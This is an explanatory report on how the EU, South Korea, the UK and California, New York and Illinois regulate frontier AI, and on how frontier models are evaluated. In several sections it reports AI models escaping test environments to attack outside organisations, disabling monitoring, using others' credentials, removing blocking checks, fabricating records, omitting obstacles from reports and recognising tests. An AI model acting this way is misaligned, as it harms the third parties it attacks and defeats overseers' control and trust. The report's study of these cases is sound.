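Two incidents in July 2026 raised the question of how early the duty begins. An OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

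In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, the Commission had asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes each company had made to its risk assessment, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

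The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have complained that current rules do not cover the testing phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagrees. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he says that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

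The text supports both sides. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may "stem from the development" of a model, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. However, the exemption is also explicit. It doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its model to attack strangers. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read them as requiring a company that sells a model to have assessed the risks of developing it, even if the development itself was exempt. That reading would still not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

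The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 5 December, the Commission had issued no fine or formal finding under Article 55.

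### Whether the AI Office can check

The usefulness of a company's reports depends on how well the AI Office can examine them. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that such a small staff should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

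Access may be as much of a problem as numbers, because a foreign government can delay an evaluation that the Commission has a legal right to carry out. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also complain that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. American food inspectors had a similar problem with meat plants' safety plans. The EU has at least opened other sources of information. Mätzler mentions a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

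### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the government. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The maximum fine is far smaller than the EU's, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and for this duty it applies only if a company disobeys an official order to correct a failure. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of this size is trivial for a frontier developer, so compliance depends on companies' concern for their reputation and their relations with the Korean government.

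The United Kingdom has not passed a comparable law, although it did more than most governments to develop voluntary practice. It hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, founded a public institute to test frontier models, and helped to organise the Seoul commitments. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but postponed the legislation. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has the technical expertise that a regulator would need, but it tests models by agreement, and British law does not require developers to give it access.

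## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two begin to apply a year later. All three laws draw heavily on the companies' own frameworks and require less than SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have.

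### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, plus some costly fine-tuned models. According to CSIS, the bill would also have required companies that supplied computing clusters to know who their customers were, and it would have placed obligations on auditors. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, including modified copies, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, they would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and the attorney general could have demanded an outside auditor's unredacted report.

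Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because he thought it too burdensome for developers, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*. He also wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 later addressed the first objection by dropping many of the bill's duties. But it still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the second objection applies to it at least as much.

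Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and testing by independent experts. It found that evidence had grown since its March draft that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of AI. It also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that somebody independent had to verify companies' claims, because tobacco companies had shown that an industry can distort what the public believes despite the available evidence.

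Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts. The California State Assembly committee described it as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and called it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

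### What the three laws require

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026). Illinois's law is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both keep the thresholds in California's SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, and share much of its wording.

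The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's or user's control. The ransomware gang in Ziosi and colleagues' example would fall outside this definition because people direct the attacks and no single attack causes $1 billion of damage.

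A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

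The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, where the EU's authority is disputed. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state must agree to the new schedule.

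Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, these laws wouldn't require the developer to report the theft, though the EU's code of practice requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. The state laws also count harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring counts too, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

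| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
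| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Large developers in New York and Illinois must also file a statement identifying their owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York's office can write regulations and require further reports, a power that California did not give its Office of Emergency Services. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* advises companies to watch for those regulations, since they could make the two laws differ more.

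In each state, the attorney general can seek the penalties in the table only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish its basic report and disclose incidents, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to. The penalties are modest. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large, whereas the EU can fine such a company €15 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, though, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy might harm it more than the penalty.

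### How compulsory audits disappeared and returned

SB 53 did not require outside audits when Wiener introduced it. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025, a month after the experts' report, and removed it before the final version, according to CSIS.

In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act also required audits and met fierce opposition. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and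 transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from technology companies. The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the act's main provisions with ones modelled on SB 53. The final law does not require audits or ban risky releases.

Hochul had a point about specificity, because a company can't easily tell whether its model poses an "unreasonable" risk if nobody has defined the term. But the amendments removed the ban without trying to define "unreasonable", even though they also created an office that could have done so by regulation.

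Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the law's most notable addition to the common template. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

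The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. If the developer of the imaginary model Heron cut its promised two weeks of outside red-teaming to three days, the auditor should find out and report it. The auditor might not have to object to the missing software tools in Heron's biological tests, since the developer never promised to provide them. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read all of it.

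These histories offer mixed evidence for the suspicion that voluntary practice limits what the law can require. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with the other bills quickly moving towards it. It attributes the loss of the strictest provisions largely to industry opposition. But Illinois added a compulsory audit less than a year after California had settled for an optional one, so California's law did not set a fixed limit on what other states could require. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

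### One clause, from a company policy to Illinois law

Company frameworks such as Anthropic's first required testing models against stated thresholds, and sixteen companies then promised to do so in the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires developers to describe in a framework how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws contain nearly the same clause.

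| Text | Who sets the thresholds | What happens if a model crosses one | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, or no release | The board, and an outside review of procedure |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | No development or release if the company can't reduce the risk enough | The public, from what the company discloses |
| SB 53, 2025 | Each large developer | Whatever its framework promises | The public, from summaries; the attorney general |
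| SB 315, 2026 | Each large developer | Whatever its framework promises | The same, plus a yearly auditor |

California's law copied the basic design of the voluntary commitments, in which the company picks the thresholds, tests against them and applies safeguards according to the results. It also allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds", which is how Anthropic's safety levels work. It added a statutory definition of the harm the thresholds are meant to prevent, a duty to publish a summary of the results, and a penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. SB 315 repeats the threshold clause word for word, adds the audit, and requires the published summaries to be machine-readable so that others can check claims about models more easily.

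The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough, but California's SB 53 doesn't include that commitment. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and leaves the decision to the developer.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model crosses the company's own threshold for biological weapons, and the safeguards aren't ready. If the company promised in its framework to withhold such a model, releasing it violates SB 53. If it promised only to consider further safeguards, it can lawfully consider them, release the model and publish a truthful summary. In Illinois, an auditor would later report whether the company had considered the safeguards as promised. The Seoul promise, which no one could have enforced, would have ruled out the release in both cases.

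On this point, the law requires less than companies had already promised in public. CSIS suspects that such provisions failed because industry opposed them and legislators thought them too prescriptive. A company may be willing to promise restraint when it decides for itself whether it has kept the promise, but still oppose a statute that would let a prosecutor decide.

New York's legislators acknowledged that their law drew on voluntary practice. In their amending bill, they found that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them gave the public information that was "consistent and sufficient". California's finding is almost identical, which is clear evidence that one state copied the other, so New York's adds little independent evidence about the industry. All three laws also require frameworks to explain how the company incorporates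 "industry-consensus best practices". Changes in voluntary practice can therefore strengthen or weaken what companies do under the laws without any further vote.

### A plan the company writes itself

All three laws mainly require a company to follow its own plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer that regrets making a stronger promise can publish a new version of its plan. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already on sale. The group also complains that California has no regular way to check whether companies keep their promises, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

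The first of these criticisms is slightly overstated. A framework has to address all ten subjects, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't comply. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about the framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so a company can't claim to run tests that it doesn't run. But a framework could address each subject weakly and still comply.

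SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a revised framework, which creates another loophole. The company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old version would have blocked, and tell the public on 31 March. The law doesn't specify which version binds the company in between.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that transparency has to come first. Legislators in 2025 had no agreed test for dangerous abilities or agreed limit on risk to write into law, and SaferAI's scores suggest that the companies had neither. Published frameworks and results let outsiders compare companies and see which safeguards are practical, so a later law can require the ones that work. The Assembly committee's analysis presents transparency as the way to make developers accountable. Employees can help with this too, because California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if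 they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts part of this. It calls SB 53 a good first step and objects mainly to using the law as a federal standard. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could strengthen SB 53 fairly quickly, whereas Congress might take years to update a law even when its members agree. The group wants any federal law to let an agency set minimum standards and respond to emergencies. It also quotes Newsom's own remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

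The disagreement is therefore largely about whether stronger requirements will follow. New York's rulemaking office and Illinois's audit are some evidence that they can. But the office's express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, and the Illinois auditor checks compliance more than adequacy. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. At the signing of SB 315, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. The comparison overstates what the law does, because carmakers must meet brake standards that they did not write.

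### Models below the threshold

The number of models the laws cover depends on their threshold of 10^26 training operations. When California passed SB 53, lawyers expected the number of models above it to grow fast. The Mondaq article cited a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer by Shen and Lim, charts training computation rising past the threshold between 2020 and 2025. But in May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the threshold in Epoch AI's estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

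Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models also fell below the threshold. The company disclosed this in a December post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and added that public estimates of its models' training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders can't easily correct such estimates, because the state laws don't require developers to publish the figure. Readers of a company's risk summary may be unable to tell whether the law required the company to publish it or the company chose to.

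A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but its main duties apply only to its frontier models. Suppose a company has an old model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a new, more capable and more dangerous one trained with 5 × 10^25. Its framework must cover the old model but can leave out the new one. The company doesn't need to publish a risk summary when it releases the new model, and California only encourages it to report incidents involving that model. For the new model, these laws leave the company with only voluntary commitments, as in 2024.

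California's whistleblower rules are an exception. They cover a frontier developer's foundation models in general, so a safety employee at this company could report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model and still be protected.

The definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. The law therefore covers a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 afterwards, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The definition doesn't mention computation used to train a different model. If a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25, the small model appears to fall below the threshold, however capable it is. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered these "distilled" models if they cost at least $5 million, but legislators dropped the provision.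 CSIS points out that it would not have covered small, powerful models made by other techniques.

Legislators could lower the compute threshold, as Anthropic has recommended. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered roughly fifteen more of the models in Epoch AI's data, but better training methods could make that figure obsolete too. The EU lets officials designate a dangerous model below its threshold. An early draft of SB 53 had a weaker version of this power, in which the attorney general would have proposed covering smaller developers and the legislature would have decided. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover any model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous year. This test would cover relatively inexpensive models from developers with large budgets, however the models were trained.

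California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These aims conflict with covering the most dangerous models, because a company can estimate computation in advance but nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. The department can only advise, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 operations unless the legislature changes it.

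### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, only California had a law of this kind in force. A year earlier, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face that July.

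California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also says the hack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

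CBS News describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both rest on rules that are older than SB 53 and not specific to AI. California may have chosen these claims partly for their remedies. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for a breach of the framework or reporting duties.

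SB 53 also doesn't clearly cover the incident. The law covers the development of frontier models, so it can apply to incidents during testing. But the attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would be a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Another episode in Bonta's complaint may fit that definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report on either event, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing anonymised yearly totals in January 2027.

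Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If he wins on this point, a developer could face court orders over its voluntary safety promises even where SB 53 doesn't apply, including promises about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

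## How frontier models are assessed in practice, and by whom

The EU's code of practice and the state laws depend on someone being able to test a frontier model and judge how dangerous it is. As of late 2026, developers still do most of that testing themselves. Government institutes and a few private organisations also examine some models, usually with the access developers choose to give them.

### What developers test and publish

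Developers can test a model during training, read its unedited reasoning and question the people who built it. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind combines them with red-teaming by specialists. In a paper published on 13 November, Anthropic argued that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply later in a long conversation.

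Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes three ways OpenAI checks whether its models behave as intended. The company runs fixed sets of tasks, which make it easy to compare one model with the next. It studies records of what models do during training and everyday use. It also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for faults in other models. These agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

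OpenAI publishes some of its results, including unflattering ones, in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report covers all publicly available models, as well as models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk, including any that carry out large-scale research without human help. Regular reports can identify dangers that appear between model releases. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and aims to have outsiders review them.

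### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. According to the UK government, AISI tests models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

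Because both institutes test unreleased models by agreement, a developer can attach conditions. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning of its systems, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from the same family may share blind spots. Open-weight models can be tested without such an agreement because anyone can download them. In 2026 AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

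AISI doesn't sell models, and it publishes results that developers may not welcome. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Government testers can also cause harm. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident in August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. A law that requires outside testing for dangerous abilities would therefore also need to require secure test environments.

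### Private evaluators

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units used to measure usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Companies therefore can't pressure METR by threatening to withhold a fee, but they can decline to invite it back. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

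Other evaluators specialise, such as Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

| Tester | Access | Timing | Independence | Publication |
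|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete | Throughout development and use | None | The company decides, beyond what the law requires |
| AISI | By agreement, except for open-weight models | Before and after release | Government body that relies on developers' cooperation | Publishes its own reports |
| CAISI | By agreement, except for open-weight models | Before release in the 2024 joint tests | Part of the Commerce Department | Has published joint reports with AISI |
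| METR | By agreement, sometimes including internal data | By arrangement, including between releases | Donations, plus free access and tokens from companies | Publishes its own conclusions, but a company may redact evidence |

### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

A cyber test whose results AISI published in December 2026 shows what a government evaluator can add to a company's own rating. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems in the real world and write working attacks for them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only the goal.

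In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in its framework. In September, it rated Astra Critical, the first model it had given that rating, OODA Loop reported. The framework requires stronger safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The fictional company did sensitive commercial research, and its defences included protected internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. Unlike in earlier tests of this kind, AISI did not plant a way in for models to find.

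Each model started from a computer connected to the network but had no login details. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance. Each model ran with its safeguards off and without internet access.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
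| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The results are unlikely to be luck, because a model that broke into this network three times in four on average would have only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

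Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders. AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. AISI had also meant for the models to break into the network's outer computers first, but a setup error let them reach protected internal systems directly. On the other hand, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

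In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help and that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The results best fit the second definition, since the models were given only a goal and had to find their own way through a hardened network. But the setup error weakens the evidence that the models could carry out the whole attack from outside. The test also provides little evidence on the first definition, which concerns many real systems. Irregular's results are more relevant to that definition, and they show a large improvement but also a limit.

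OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, so AISI's test only confirmed the company's judgment. An outside test matters more when a company gives its model a reassuring rating, because the company then has a commercial interest in that rating being right. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model the following week. The public didn't learn the results until 1 December, after the launch.

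### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI in its own research. If AI speeds up research, models may gain dangerous abilities before their developer has prepared safeguards. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, shared results from unreleased models and let it interview staff.

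METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

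The estimate depends on a benchmark index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the company's by the same amount.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information from the published version, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this because it had kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust but can't check the reasoning.

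Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing the causes of the acceleration could increase the risk that METR was investigating. It justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a government office with adequate security. Anthropic's statement did not address sharing the evidence with such an office.

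METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and found that the public version understated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

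The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold near that speed, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

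In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and had objected to the report's use of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic then gave METR much more access for the next review. That speaks well of Anthropic, but it also means that the most thorough outside assessment of a frontier developer was done at a company that wanted to be assessed.

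### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can speak to them freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

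The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company has good reason to control who sends its secrets to another organisation, even a trusted one. But if employees don't know what they may share, the cautious ones will tell an evaluator less than it needs. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois may not help, since they cover reports to the authorities about specific dangers, and METR is a private body. A written agreement between the company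 and the evaluator could state which employees may speak to the evaluator and about what.

### When a model suspects a test

Outside access doesn't solve every problem with the evidence, because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to see whether it behaved as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 per cent of cases, though it may not have changed its behaviour in all of them.

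Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In 43 per cent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked that awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

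A developer can't assume that test results overstate how well its models behave in real use. In a study that Infobae describes, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models heeded warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, and their success depended on what they thought it was for. They succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in 23 per cent when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The match between test and real use was only approximate.

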